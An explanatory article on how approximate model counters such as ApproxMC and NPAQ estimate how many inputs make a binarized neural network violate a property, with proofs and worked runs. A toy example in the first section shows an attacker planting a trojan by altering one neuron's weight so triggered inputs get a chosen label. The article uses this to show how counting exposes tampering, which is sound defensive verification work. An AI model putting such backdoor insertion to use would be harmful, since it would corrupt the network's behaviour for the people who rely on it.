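# What an (epsilon, delta) approximate model count certifies about a neural network

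## Counting the inputs on which a binarized network fails

An approximate model counter is a program that estimates how many assignments of true and false to a set of variables satisfy a logical formula. With probability at least 1 - delta, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + epsilon of the true count. If a neural network can be translated into such a formula, the same program can estimate how many inputs make the network fail in a specified way. Engineers like binarized neural networks (BNNs) for small devices because they need little memory and run fast. BNNs also suit this kind of counting best, because every weight and neuron value takes one of two values, so a formula over bits can describe exactly what the network computes.

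### Whether a violation exists, and how many there are

Most work on verifying neural networks addresses the yes/no question of whether a network's output meets a condition, called a property, for every input in a region. The user chooses the property and the region. Verifiers search for a violation, which is an input in the region for which the property fails. In the standard reading, given in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), SAT comes with a violating input, and UNSAT proves that the property holds throughout the region.

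A verifier returns UNSAT when no input violates the property and SAT when at least one does, so a network with one violation and a network with a billion get the same answer. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out that a yes/no verifier therefore cannot rank two networks that both fail somewhere, or give the probability of hitting a failure.

Trained networks usually do fail on some input. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the randomness of training. Designers claim only that a network behaves well with high probability, so a single violating input is no surprise. The benchmark used in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) supports this. Of its 960 questions of the form "does a small change to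 this image change the label?", only 125 came back UNSAT, meaning that no such change exists. The other 835 all have the same unhelpful answer, that such a change exists.

### A network small enough to count by hand

A BNN neuron adds up bits and compares the sum with a threshold. Given input bits x1 to xn, weights w1 to wn that are each +1 or -1, and a whole-number bias b, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when

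w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn + b ≥ 0.

Since ¬x = 1 - x, a weight of -1 on x contributes ¬x - 1 to the sum. After negating the bits with weight -1 and moving the constants to the right-hand side, the neuron outputs 1 when at least t of its n bits are 1. Here t is the number of negative weights minus b.

Baluta and colleagues illustrate their method on a network f with three input bits, five hidden neurons and one output y:

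- v1 = 1 when x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2
- v2 = 1 when x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 1
- v3 = 1 when ¬x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1
- v4 = 1 when x1 + x2 + ¬x3 ≥ 1
- v5 = 1 when ¬x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 1
- y = 1 when v1 + v2 + v3 + v4 + v5 ≥ 5

So y is 1 only when all five hidden neurons are 1. The neuron v1 is 1 on the four inputs with two or more ones. Each of the others is 0 on a single input: v2 on 010, v3 on 100, v4 on 001 and v5 on 110. Since v1 is already 0 on 010, 100 and 001, only v5 changes the output further, by excluding 110. The function f therefore outputs 1 on 011, 101 and 111.

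In a trojan attack, the attacker alters a network so that inputs with a chosen pattern, the trigger, receive a label the attacker chooses. Suppose an attacker does this to f with the trigger x3 = 1 and the label 0. The attacker sets the weight of x2 in v1 to zero, which changes that neuron's condition to x1 + x3 ≥ 2, and leaves the rest of f unchanged. The resulting network is f2.

| x1 x2 x3 | f | f2 | Trigger present | Violation in f | Violation in f2 |
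|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | no | | |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | no | | |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | | yes |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | no | | |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | | |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | no | | |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | | |

A defender wants no input with the trigger to get label 0, so the violations are the inputs with (x3 = 1) and (y = 0). Baluta and colleagues call this conjunction the trojan property. In their notation, the property P describes the inputs to count, which for a safety requirement are the failures. Counting by hand gives one violation for f and two for f2.

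A yes/no verifier returns SAT for both the original and the tampered network, but the count rises from 1 to 2. The same example includes a failed attack, f1, in which the attacker disconnects the inputs of v2, v3 and v4, fixing all three at 1. Those neurons never affected the output, so f1 computes the same function as f and its count stays at 1.

### Turning the network into a formula

Nobody can fill in such a table for a network with a hundred input bits, so the counting has to run on a formula instead. Model counters mostly take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A clause is a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or", and a CNF formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". The condition for v1, "at least two of three", becomes

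(x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3),

because at least two of the bits are 1 exactly when every pair contains a 1. Four assignments satisfy this formula, and that number is its model count.

NPAQ (short for Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), the tool that Baluta and colleagues built, does the translation in two stages. It begins by clearing out the real numbers. A trained BNN has real-valued biases, and it also has batch normalization, a rescaling step with constants that training fixes. For v1 the example uses a bias of -2.0 and rescaling constants 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and -0.37, with inputs that take the values -1 and +1. Substituting them gives

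(x1 + x2 + x3 - 2.0 + 0.37) · 0.8 + 2.0 ≥ 0,

or x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ -0.87. Rewriting each input as twice a 0/1 bit minus one turns this into "the sum of the bits is at least 1.065". A sum of bits is a whole number, so the threshold rounds up to 2 and the rounding loses nothing.

The second stage turns thresholds into clauses. The pairwise trick above does not scale, because "at least 50 of 100 bits" would need one clause for every set of 51 bits, roughly 10^29 clauses. NPAQ instead describes a small circuit that sorts the bits, adds an extra variable for the output of each gate, and requires the sorted list to have a 1 at the position set by the threshold. The formula then grows only linearly with the size of the network. NPAQ joins these clauses to the clauses for the property and passes the result to ApproxMC, a counter that cuts down the solutions with random parity constraints and counts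 those that remain.

Helper variables can make a naive count too high, though. The altered neuron in f2, x1 + x3 ≥ 2, is encoded as a single comparator that outputs the larger and the smaller of the two bits, and the formula requires the smaller to be 1. Only x1 = x3 = 1 meets this requirement, but the clauses leave the variable for the larger output free to be 0 or 1. The formula therefore has two satisfying assignments, although only one input satisfies the neuron's condition.

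Dividing by two would work here but not in general, because different inputs can have different numbers of duplicates. *Exploiting Treewidth for Projected Model Counting and its Limits* (2018) gives the example of a formula in four variables whose 6 models contain only 4 distinct settings of the two variables of interest. Two of those settings extend to a full model in two ways, and the other two in only one.

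The remedy is a projected count. The user chooses a subset of the variables, and the counter counts the distinct settings of that subset that extend to at least one satisfying assignment of the whole formula. NPAQ uses the input bits as this subset. *Projected Model Counting* (2015) states that a plain count is correct only if the original variables determine the added ones. In NPAQ, the input determines the variables for hidden neurons but not the sorting variables, so the projection is needed. Baluta and colleagues prove that, for their encoding, the projected count equals the number of inputs with the stated behaviour.

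The helper variables far outnumber the inputs. NPAQ's formulas reach about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, for networks with at most 51,410 parameters and inputs of 100 or 66 bits. The later counter by Yang and colleagues avoids most of this added size by handling the threshold conditions directly, without helper variables.

A count of the inputs on which a binarized neural network (BNN) fails applies only to the BNN, not to the ordinary network from which it was converted. Marzari and colleagues note that violations generally do not survive the conversion in either direction.

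### Why the count is approximate

Exact counting over BNNs is #P-hard. The class NP contains questions of the form "is there a solution?", where a computer can check any proposed solution quickly, and the class #P contains the matching questions "how many solutions are there?". A fast method for any #P-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in #P, and hardly anyone expects such a method to exist.

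Baluta and colleagues prove this by translating in the other direction, from formulas to networks. Given any CNF formula, they build a BNN with one neuron per clause, which outputs 1 when at least one item in the clause is true, and a final neuron that outputs 1 when all the clause neurons do. (The neurons v2 to v5 above have the clause form, and y is the final neuron.) The network outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that are models of the formula, so an exact counter for BNNs could also count the models of any CNF formula exactly.

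Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when it is easy to tell that one exists. Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula without negations, but counting the solutions of such formulas is still intractable, as Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) report in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*.

### The guarantee

Write N for the true projected count and c for the number that the counter returns. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a parameter δ, and the guarantee is

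Pr[ N/(1+ε) ≤ c ≤ (1+ε)·N ] ≥ 1 - δ,

where the probability is over the counter's own random choices. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) states it in this form for ApproxMC, for any ε above 0 and any δ above 0 and up to 1. Baluta and colleagues use the same inequality and also cap ε at 1. Papers in this area tend to call δ the "confidence parameter", which invites a misreading: δ bounds the chance of failure, so a smaller δ is the stricter choice.

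Both NPAQ and the newer counter of Yang and colleagues run by default with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which means that the reported count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. If the true count is 1,000, any estimate from 556 to 1,800 is within tolerance. Conversely, when a run is within tolerance and reports c, the true count lies between c/1.8 and 1.8c.

For the toy network f, with N = 1, the band runs from 0.56 to 1.8, and the only whole number inside is 1. For the toy network f2, with N = 2, the whole numbers inside are 2 and 3. If there are no violations, both ends of the band are 0 and a run within tolerance must return exactly 0. A count within tolerance therefore also settles whether any violation exists, which is one way to see why ApproxMC needs a SAT solver (a program that finds a satisfying assignment or reports that none exists).

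### From a count to a fraction

A raw count is hard to interpret without the number of inputs that could have failed. Dividing the count by the size of the input region gives the violation fraction. That size is known exactly, so the estimated fraction has the same error factor of 1 + ε as the count. The fraction depends on the region, so the choice needs some care. The single violation of f is 1/8 of all inputs but 1/4 of those that carry the trigger.

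In the robustness experiments of Baluta and colleagues, the inputs are 10×10 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, and the region is the set of images that differ from a given test image in a few pixels. There are 5,051 images within two flips of a test image, counting the image itself. For the BNN with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, NPAQ reported an average of 561 misclassified images over 30 test images, about 11.1% of the region. For three flips the average was 26,631, or 16.47%. That percentage fits a region of the 161,700 images with exactly three flips, although the paper defines the property to allow three or fewer.

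Regions of this size don't strictly need a counter, because a computer could run such a small network on every image in them. The trojan and fairness queries cover 2^96 and 2^66 inputs, too many to run one by one.

Dividing by the size of the region also gives every input in it the same weight. The resulting fraction is the probability of a violation when an input is drawn uniformly at random, but real inputs are rarely distributed that way. Baluta and colleagues mention weighted counting, in which the user assigns each input its own probability, as an extension for future work. They also trained the same one-layer network with a trojan aimed at the label 9. After 30 rounds of training, the attack succeeded on 77.70% of test images carrying the trigger, while NPAQ estimated a success rate of 0.19% over all possible images carrying it. The count's tolerance, a factor of 1.8 either way, is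 far too small to explain this difference. The two rates measure different things, because nearly all of the 2^96 images look like static and the count gives each of them the same weight as an image of a handwritten digit.

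## How the counter produces its estimate

Suppose a BNN has 100 input bits and 2^50 of its inputs violate the property. A SAT solver that found a thousand violations per second would need more than 35,000 years to list them all. ApproxMC instead splits the violations at random into many groups of roughly equal size, counts one group exactly by listing its few dozen violations, and multiplies that count by the number of groups. If there are 2^44 groups and the chosen one holds 61 violations, the estimate is 61 × 2^44.

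The scheme goes back to Larry Stockmeyer, who studied in 1983 how well one can estimate a count using only a procedure that tells whether a solution exists. Meel and Akshay (2020) note in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* that the randomized form of the idea is missing from the 1983 paper, although later authors credit him with it. Solvers of the time were too weak to build a useful counter on it. Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi presented a practical counter, ApproxMC, in 2013 and a much faster version, ApproxMC2, in 2016. Meel's doctoral thesis, *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2017), gives the 2016 algorithm and its proof in full, and later versions keep the algorithm's structure.

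### The steps

ApproxMC receives a formula, the variables to project onto (for a BNN, the input bits), ε and δ. It then does the following:

1. Compute a threshold from ε, equal to 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1+ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)².
2. List violations one by one until there are no more or the list reaches the threshold. If the violations run out first, return their exact number and stop.
3. Otherwise draw a sequence of random XOR constraints on the input bits. Find the smallest m for which the first m constraints leave fewer violations than the threshold.
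4. Count the violations that remain, which form the cell, and multiply by 2^m.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for t rounds with fresh constraints, where t depends on δ.
6. Return the median of the t estimates.

For ε = 0.8 the threshold is 9.84 × 1.444 × 5.0625, or about 71.96. Meel's version of the formula adds 1, and the implementation in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* uses the whole number 73, so a cell is small enough when it holds at most 72 violations. The machine-checked proof still applies because it only requires a threshold of at least 71.96.

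To list violations, the program calls the SAT solver, reads the input bits from the assignment it finds, adds a clause that forbids this setting of the input bits, and calls the solver again. The clause contains only the input bits, so it removes every assignment with that input, and the program counts each input once, which gives a projected count. The list is complete when the solver returns UNSAT.

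Step 2 handles small counts without randomness. For the toy network f, the solver finds the violation 001 and returns UNSAT on the next call, so ApproxMC returns 1. For f2 it returns 2, and for a property without violations the first call returns UNSAT and the result is 0. At ε = 0.8, ApproxMC returns the exact count for any property with up to 72 violations, whether the network has 3 inputs or 100, as long as the solver finishes.

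An XOR constraint fixes whether a random subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each bit is in the subset with probability 1/2, and a coin flip decides between odd and even. On three input bits, the constraint "x1 + x3 is odd" keeps 001, 011, 100 and 110, which is half of the inputs. On 100 input bits, a constraint involves 50 on average. A set of m constraints divides the inputs into 2^m cells, one for each pattern of odd and even, and the coin flips select one cell.

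ApproxMC leaves the formula at its original size and gets its accuracy by counting a cell of several dozen solutions. A simpler counter would add constraints until the cell is empty and estimate the count from the number of constraints added. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues, 2015) gives a factor of 16 for the accuracy of such a counter. Stockmeyer sharpened this kind of estimate by joining several copies of the formula, each with its own variables. Five copies of a formula with N solutions have N^5 solutions, so an error of a factor of 16 in N^5 is an error of a factor of only about 1.74 in N. But the solver then has to handle a formula five times as large, and NPAQ's formulas already reach millions of variables.

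### A run with 2^50 violations

On the 100-input network, step 2 stops when the list reaches 73 violations, and the rounds begin. In each round the program draws 99 constraints, one fewer than the number of input bits, and always adds them in the same order. The cell for m + 1 constraints is therefore part of the cell for m constraints. Each constraint halves the remaining violations on average, so the expected cell sizes are:

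- 256 after 42 constraints
- 128 after 43
- 64 after 44
- 32 after 45

Most rounds stop at m = 44, where the expected cell size first falls below 73. The actual size varies around 64 with a standard deviation of 8, so occasionally the cell still holds 73 or more violations after 44 constraints and the round goes on to m = 45. To stop at m = 43, a round would need a cell with 72 or fewer violations, about five standard deviations below the average of 128.

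Nine rounds might turn out like this (the cell sizes are invented):

| Round | m | Violations in the cell | Estimate | Estimate / true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 61 | 61 × 2^44 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 44 | 70 | 70 × 2^44 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 45 | 38 | 76 × 2^44 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 44 | 58 | 58 × 2^44 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 44 | 66 | 66 × 2^44 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 44 | 52 | 52 × 2^44 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 45 | 37 | 74 × 2^44 | 1.16 |
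| 8 | 44 | 69 | 69 × 2^44 | 1.08 |
| 9 | 44 | 63 | 63 × 2^44 | 0.98 |

The median comes from round 5, so the program returns 66 × 2^44 = 1,161,084,278,931,456. The true count is 1,125,899,906,842,624, so the estimate is 3% too high. Dividing both counts by 2^100 gives an estimated violation fraction of 9.2 × 10^-16 and a true fraction of 8.9 × 10^-16.

With a tolerance of 0.8, a round that stops at m = 44 is acceptable if its cell holds at least 36 violations, since 64/1.8 is about 35.6. It can overestimate by a factor of at most 1.125, because the threshold caps the cell at 72 and 72/64 is 1.125.

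Because the cells are nested, they never get larger as m grows, so the program can find the right m without testing every value from 1 to 44. In Meel's description, the search takes a few single steps, then doubles m until the cell is small enough, then bisects. For this network it would test 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, then 48, 40, 44, 42 and 43. That makes 13 tests, compared with 44 for a search in single steps. Later rounds start from the m at which the previous round stopped and usually need two tests, one to confirm that the cell is small enough at 44 and one to confirm that it is still too large at 43.

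### Why it is enough that pairs are independent

The estimate's accuracy depends on how typical the cell is. Let N be the number of violations, X the number in the cell after m constraints, and μ = N/2^m. Each violation satisfies all m constraints with probability 1/2^m, so the average of X is μ.

X is a sum of N terms, one per violation, each equal to 1 if the violation is in the cell and 0 if it isn't. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances of its terms plus a covariance for every pair of terms. If any two violations land in the cell independently of each other, the covariances are all zero, even if larger groups of violations are not independent. The variance is then N · (1/2^m) · (1 - 1/2^m), which is less than μ, so a cell with an average size of 64 has a standard deviation of at most 8.

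Random XOR constraints have this pairwise independence. For example, the two violations of f2, 001 and 011, differ only in x2. With probability 1/2, a random constraint leaves out x2, and then it is equally likely to keep both violations or remove both. Otherwise it includes x2 and keeps exactly one of them. It therefore keeps both with probability 1/4, the same as for two independent events of probability 1/2. The same argument works for any two different inputs, since they differ in at least one bit.

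The independence does not extend to four inputs. If a constraint keeps 000, 011 and 101, it must also keep 110, because the parity of 110 is always the sum of the parities of the other three. This rules out the strong bounds that statisticians use for fully independent draws. The proof can still use Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean and the variance:

Pr[ |X - μ| ≥ a·μ ] ≤ Var(X) / (a·μ)² ≤ 1 / (a²·μ).

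The estimate is within tolerance if the cell size differs from its average μ by at most aμ, where a = ε/(1+ε). For ε = 0.8, a is 0.444, and the chance of a larger deviation is at most 5.0625/μ. This bound is 0.079 when μ is 64 and 0.158 when μ is 32. It depends on N only through μ, which the program controls by choosing m.

The proof requires even less than pairwise independence. Long XOR constraints slow SAT solvers down, so Meel and Akshay built a version of the counter, ApproxMC5, in which later constraints include each bit with a probability well below 1/2. These shorter constraints are no longer pairwise independent, and the variance can exceed the mean, but Meel and Akshay prove that it stays within a chosen constant factor of the mean (1.1 in their experiments). With the threshold adjusted for this factor, the (ε, δ) guarantee still holds, and the counter ran significantly faster on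 a set of 1,893 benchmark formulas.

### Where the 0.36 comes from

Chebyshev's inequality applies to a value of m fixed in advance, but the program picks m after checking the cells. A round could stop too early, because a cell happened to be nearly empty, or too late. Meel's proof covers all the stopping points by analyzing only four of them.

Let m* be the number of constraints for which the average cell size is at least 4.92 · (1 + 1/ε)² but less than twice that. At ε = 0.8, this range is 24.9 to 49.8. With 2^50 violations, m* is 45 and the average cell size is 2^50 / 2^45 = 32. A round can return an estimate outside the tolerance only if at least one of the following events occurs.

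| Event | Smallest possible average cell size | General bound | Bound for N = 2^50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With m* - 3 constraints, the cell is already below the threshold | 199 | 1/62.5 = 0.016 | 0.008 |
| With m* - 2 constraints, the cell is below its average divided by 1.8 | 99.6 | 1/20.68 = 0.048 | 0.038 |
| With m* - 1 constraints, the cell is below its average divided by 1.8 | 49.8 | 1/10.84 = 0.092 | 0.073 |
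| With m* constraints, the cell is below its average divided by 1.8 or above 1.444 times its average | 24.9 | 1/4.92 = 0.203 | 0.158 |

Four events are enough because the cells are nested. If a round stops before m* - 3, the cell at m* - 3 is no larger than the one where the round stopped, so the first event has occurred. If a round stops after m*, the cell at m* must have held at least 72 violations. Its average size is below 49.8, so it held more than 1.444 times the average, which the last row covers.

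The threshold prevents a large overestimate at m* - 1 and m* - 2, so at those values the table lists only cells that are too small. The formula for the threshold also comes from this limit on overestimates. The average cell size at m* - 1 is at least 49.8, and 1.444 × 49.8 is 71.96.

The bound for m* is Chebyshev's inequality with μ = 24.9, since 5.0625/24.9 is 1/4.92. The other three use a one-sided inequality, which the thesis credits to Paley and Zygmund:

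Pr[ X ≤ β·μ ] ≤ 1 / (1 + (1-β)²·μ).

At m* - 1, β is 1/1.8 and μ is at least 49.8, so (1-β)²·μ is at least 9.84 and the bound is 1/10.84, or about 0.092. The four general bounds add up to 0.016 + 0.048 + 0.092 + 0.203, or just under 0.36.

For any formula, a single round therefore has at most a 0.36 probability of returning an estimate outside the tolerance. For 2^50 violations, the same argument lowers this bound to about 0.28 because the average cell sizes are larger than the minimum. Actual miss rates can be much lower. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) reports that one call of an ApproxMC2-style counter missed in 1.04% of cases in experiments on the outputs of digital circuits.

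The machine-checked proof in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* confirmed the four bounds but showed that the bound of 1/62.5 holds only for ε ≤ 1, a condition missing from the published proof. At ε = 1, the average cell size at m* - 3 is at least 157.4 and the threshold is 59.04, so the one-sided inequality only just gives 1/62.5. Without the condition, the formal proof gives only 1/10.84 for this event, which would bring the sum of the four bounds to more than 0.36. The omission makes no difference at the usual setting of ε = 0.8.

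### Nine rounds and a median

A 36% chance of a miss is too high for most purposes, and repetition brings it down. In nine rounds the median is the fifth estimate in order of size. If at least five of the nine are within tolerance, they sit next to each other in the sorted list, and any five neighbours out of nine include the middle one. The median can therefore be wrong only if five or more rounds miss. For independent rounds that each miss with probability 0.36, the probability of exactly k misses is C(9,k) · 0.36^k · 0.64^(9-k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of nine:

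- 5 misses: 126 × 0.36^5 × 0.64^4 = 0.1278
- 6 misses: 84 × 0.36^6 × 0.64^3 = 0.0479
- 7 misses: 36 × 0.36^7 × 0.64^2 = 0.0116
- 8 misses: 9 × 0.36^8 × 0.64 = 0.0016
- 9 misses: 0.36^9 = 0.0001

The sum is 0.189, which is below δ = 0.2. With seven rounds, the median can be wrong if four or more miss, and the corresponding sum is 0.1541 + 0.0520 + 0.0098 + 0.0008 = 0.217. That is slightly too high, so the program runs nine rounds. (It uses an odd number so that the median is always one of the estimates.)

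Published pseudocode often gives a different rule, t = 17 · log2(3/δ) rounded up, which would mean 67 rounds for δ = 0.2. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) explains that the implementation instead uses the binomial calculation to find the smallest odd t that suffices.

The calculation assumes that the rounds produce independent estimates, which they do because each round draws its own constraints. Each round begins its search at the m where the previous one stopped, but this affects only how long the search takes. For a given sequence of constraints, there is a single m at which the cell first drops below the threshold, and the search finds it from any starting point.

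The median works better than an average here because one round that stopped far too late could return an estimate many times too large. That estimate could pull the average out of tolerance but would barely affect the median.

When each round has up to a 36% chance of missing, adding rounds lowers the median's chance of missing slowly. Yang and Meel show that, when there are many rounds, each extra round multiplies the bound on that chance by 2·√(p(1-p)), where p is the bound for one round. For p = 0.36 this factor is 0.96, so an extra round lowers the bound by only about 4%. At ε = 0.8, the counter needs 21 rounds to reach δ = 0.1 and 117 to reach δ = 0.001.

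### The number of solver calls

The two parameters do separate jobs. ε sets the threshold, and with it the number of violations that the program counts in each round:

| ε | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 59.0 |
| 0.8 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 118.1 |
| 0.1 | 1,298.9 |

Lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 multiplies the threshold by 18, because the required cell size grows roughly as 1/ε². δ sets only the number of rounds.

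In the run with 2^50 violations, a test that finds the cell too large takes 73 solver calls, all returning SAT. A test on a small cell takes one call per violation in the cell, plus a final call that returns UNSAT. The 13 tests of the first round take about 800 calls in total, and each of the eight later rounds takes about 140. Including the 73 calls of step 2, the run takes roughly 2,000 calls. At the same threshold, a search that adds one constraint at a time, as the 2013 version did, would take about 3,200 calls per round and 29,000 in all.

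Implementations need fewer calls than this because they store the violations they have found. Any violation that satisfies 44 constraints also satisfies the first 43, so when the search steps back from 44 constraints to 43, about 64 of the 73 violations it needs are already stored.

In general the number of calls grows in proportion to (1/ε²) · log n · log(1/δ), where n is the number of input bits. The 2013 version had n in place of log n. *Approximate Model Counting* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can improve on the log n factor, except possibly by a factor of log log n. Stockmeyer had already shown in 1983 why about log2 n calls are needed if the solver answers only yes or no. For a fixed ε, a counter has to distinguish about n possible sizes (a count near 2, near 4, near 8 and so on), and each answer can at best halve the number of candidates.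 The 2023 proof also covers real SAT solvers, which can return a satisfying assignment and so give n bits of information per call instead of one.

Few of the SAT solver calls decide the result. Each SAT answer comes with an assignment that is easy to check by substitution. An UNSAT answer is harder to check, but each round needs only the one that ends its final count. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* therefore checks only nine UNSAT answers for a run at ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, though the run may make thousands of calls.

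### Changes to the constants since 2016

ApproxMC3 and ApproxMC4 made the solver faster on formulas with XOR constraints without changing the counting algorithm. Yang and Meel changed the algorithm in 2023. They noticed that the old proof counts every miss against the median, although misses in opposite directions cancel. If three of nine rounds are too low and two are too high, five rounds have missed, but the median, which is the fifth estimate in order of size, is still within tolerance. The median misses only if at least five rounds miss in the same direction.

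A better bound then requires separate limits on the chances of underestimating and overestimating, and the old algorithm gave no useful ones. Yang and Meel obtained them by rounding. When a cell holds fewer violations than a fixed minimum, the program multiplies that minimum by 2^m instead of the actual number. A round that stopped at m = 44 with only 30 violations would underestimate 2^50 by more than the tolerance allows, and rounding up can bring the estimate back within it. At ε = 0.8, the number of rounds falls from 21 to 5 for δ = 0.1 and from 117 to 19 for δ = 0.001. Each round takes as long as before, so the running time falls almost in proportion. On 1,890 benchmark formulas, the new version, which later became ApproxMC6, was about four times as fast as ApproxMC4. The certified counter of 2024 still doesn't round, which is why it needs nine rounds at δ = 0.2.

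In *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025) conclude that earlier researchers chose the threshold formula, including its constant 9.84, to keep the proof simple, since it holds one of the intermediate quantities constant for every ε. They reworked the correctness proof of ApproxMC6 without fixing the constants, wrote down the conditions under which it still holds, and searched for the values that minimize the expected running time. Their version, FlexMC, gives the same (ε, δ) guarantee and ran 1.65 to 2.46 times faster than ApproxMC6, depending on ε. They also mention a newer variant of ApproxMC that works only for ε above 1, so it does not apply to the BNN counters, which use 0.8.

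## Whose randomness the confidence describes

The 80% probability in the default guarantee comes entirely from the counter's random choices. The network, the property and the true count N stay fixed, even if N is unknown, and only the XOR constraints change between runs.

With 100 input bits, one constraint takes 101 coin flips, one for each input bit and one for the choice between odd and even. A round draws 99 constraints and a run has nine rounds, so a run takes 9 × 99 × 101 = 89,991 flips. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* gives the number of flips for t rounds and n input bits as t × (n - 1) × (n + 1). The probability space is the set of 2^89,991 possible lists of flips, all equally likely. The guarantee is that, for any given formula, at least 80% of these lists lead to an estimate within tolerance.

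SAT solvers often make their own random choices during search, but the guarantee does not depend on those choices. The solver lists every violation in a small cell, so the order in which it finds them does not affect the count.

### A case small enough to list

Soos, Gocht and Meel, who wrote the fourth version of ApproxMC, include an example in the tool's README. The formula has 500 variables and a single clause, x3 ∨ x4, and the user asks for the projected count on seven variables: 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The clause rules out one of the four settings of x3 and x4, so 96 of the 128 settings of the seven variables are solutions. That is more than 72, so the counter has to use constraints.

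There are 128 possible subsets of seven variables and two parities, which makes 256 equally likely choices for the first constraint. The outcome of each is easy to work out:

| Variables in the constraint | Number of constraints | Solutions left | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 1, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 248 | 48 | 96 |
| Only x3, only x4, or just these two; odd | 3 | 64 | 128 |
| Only x3, only x4, or just these two; even | 3 | 32 | 64 |
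| None; odd | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None; even | 1 | 96 | the round continues |

For N = 96 and ε = 0.8, the tolerance runs from 53.3 to 172.8. The estimates in the first three rows, which cover 254 of the 256 constraints, fall inside it. An estimate of 0 falls outside, and so does the 48 × 4 = 192 that the continuing round almost always gives. A single round therefore misses with probability just under 2/256, or 0.8%, and the misses are split about evenly between too low and too high. The median of nine rounds is wrong only if at least five rounds miss in the same direction, which happens about twice in ten billion runs. The logged run in the README ends with the correct count of 96.

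This calculation involves no random choice of input. It also shows how far the true reliability can exceed the guaranteed 80%. The guarantee is that low because it has to hold for every formula, including those whose solutions are arranged much less favorably.

### Random inputs and random training examples

Two better-known kinds of guarantee also have an ε and a δ, and in both of them the randomness comes from data.

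In Monte Carlo sampling, a tester runs the network on randomly drawn inputs and reports the fraction that violate the property. The confidence describes the random draw of those inputs. A different draw could give a different fraction, but most draws give one close to the true fraction. If the inputs are not independent draws from the intended distribution, the stated confidence is wrong.

The other is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The counter's guarantee is named after it, and Baluta and colleagues call their guarantee "PAC-style". In PAC learning, a program receives random labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling new ones. With probability at least 1 - δ over the random choice of examples, the rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most ε.

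| | Sampling test inputs | PAC learning | ApproxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | The test inputs | The training examples | The XOR constraints |
| What stays fixed | The network and its violation fraction | The source of examples and the correct labels | The network, the property and the count |
| What ε limits | Difference between measured and true fraction | Error rate of the learned rule | Ratio between estimate and true count |

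An ApproxMC run starts after the network is finished and involves no learning or examples, so "80% confidence" gives no information about how the network will do on data it has not seen. The count has the same guarantee whether the network was trained on good or poor data.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) examines tools that estimate probabilities by random simulation and reports that many of them give incorrect results more often than they claim. This can happen with the textbook 95% interval for a fraction, which is the measured value plus or minus 1.96 times an estimated standard error. If the true violation fraction is 1 in 10,000 and the tester draws 1,000 random inputs, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is a violation. The measured fraction and the estimated standard error are then both 0, so the interval contains only 0 and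 misses the true fraction. The interval therefore fails at least 90% of the time instead of 5%. ApproxMC's proof avoids this problem because it uses Chebyshev's inequality and a similar one-sided bound, which hold for every N and do not assume a bell curve.

### After the run

Suppose a run at the default settings returns c = 66 × 2^44. The 80% confidence means that if we compute the range from c/1.8 to 1.8c after every run, it will contain the true count N in at least 80% of runs. It is not the probability that N lies in the range from this particular run. The coin flips are over and N was never random, so N either is in that range or isn't.

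A probability for N itself, given the result, is a posterior probability, so it requires a prior, meaning a view of how likely different values of N were before the run. It also requires knowing what the counter returns when its estimate falls outside the ε bound, which the (ε, δ) guarantee does not specify.

Suppose a company has 1,000 networks, of which 990 have 2^20 violations and ten have 2^50. An inspector picks one at random, counts its violations and gets 2^50. If the inspector's counter is right 80% of the time and returns 2^50 whenever it misses, it satisfies the default guarantee. Run on all 1,000 networks, it would on average report 2^50 for 198 of the 990 that have 2^20 violations and for all ten that have 2^50. The chance that the inspector's network really has 2^50 violations is therefore 10/208, or about 5%.

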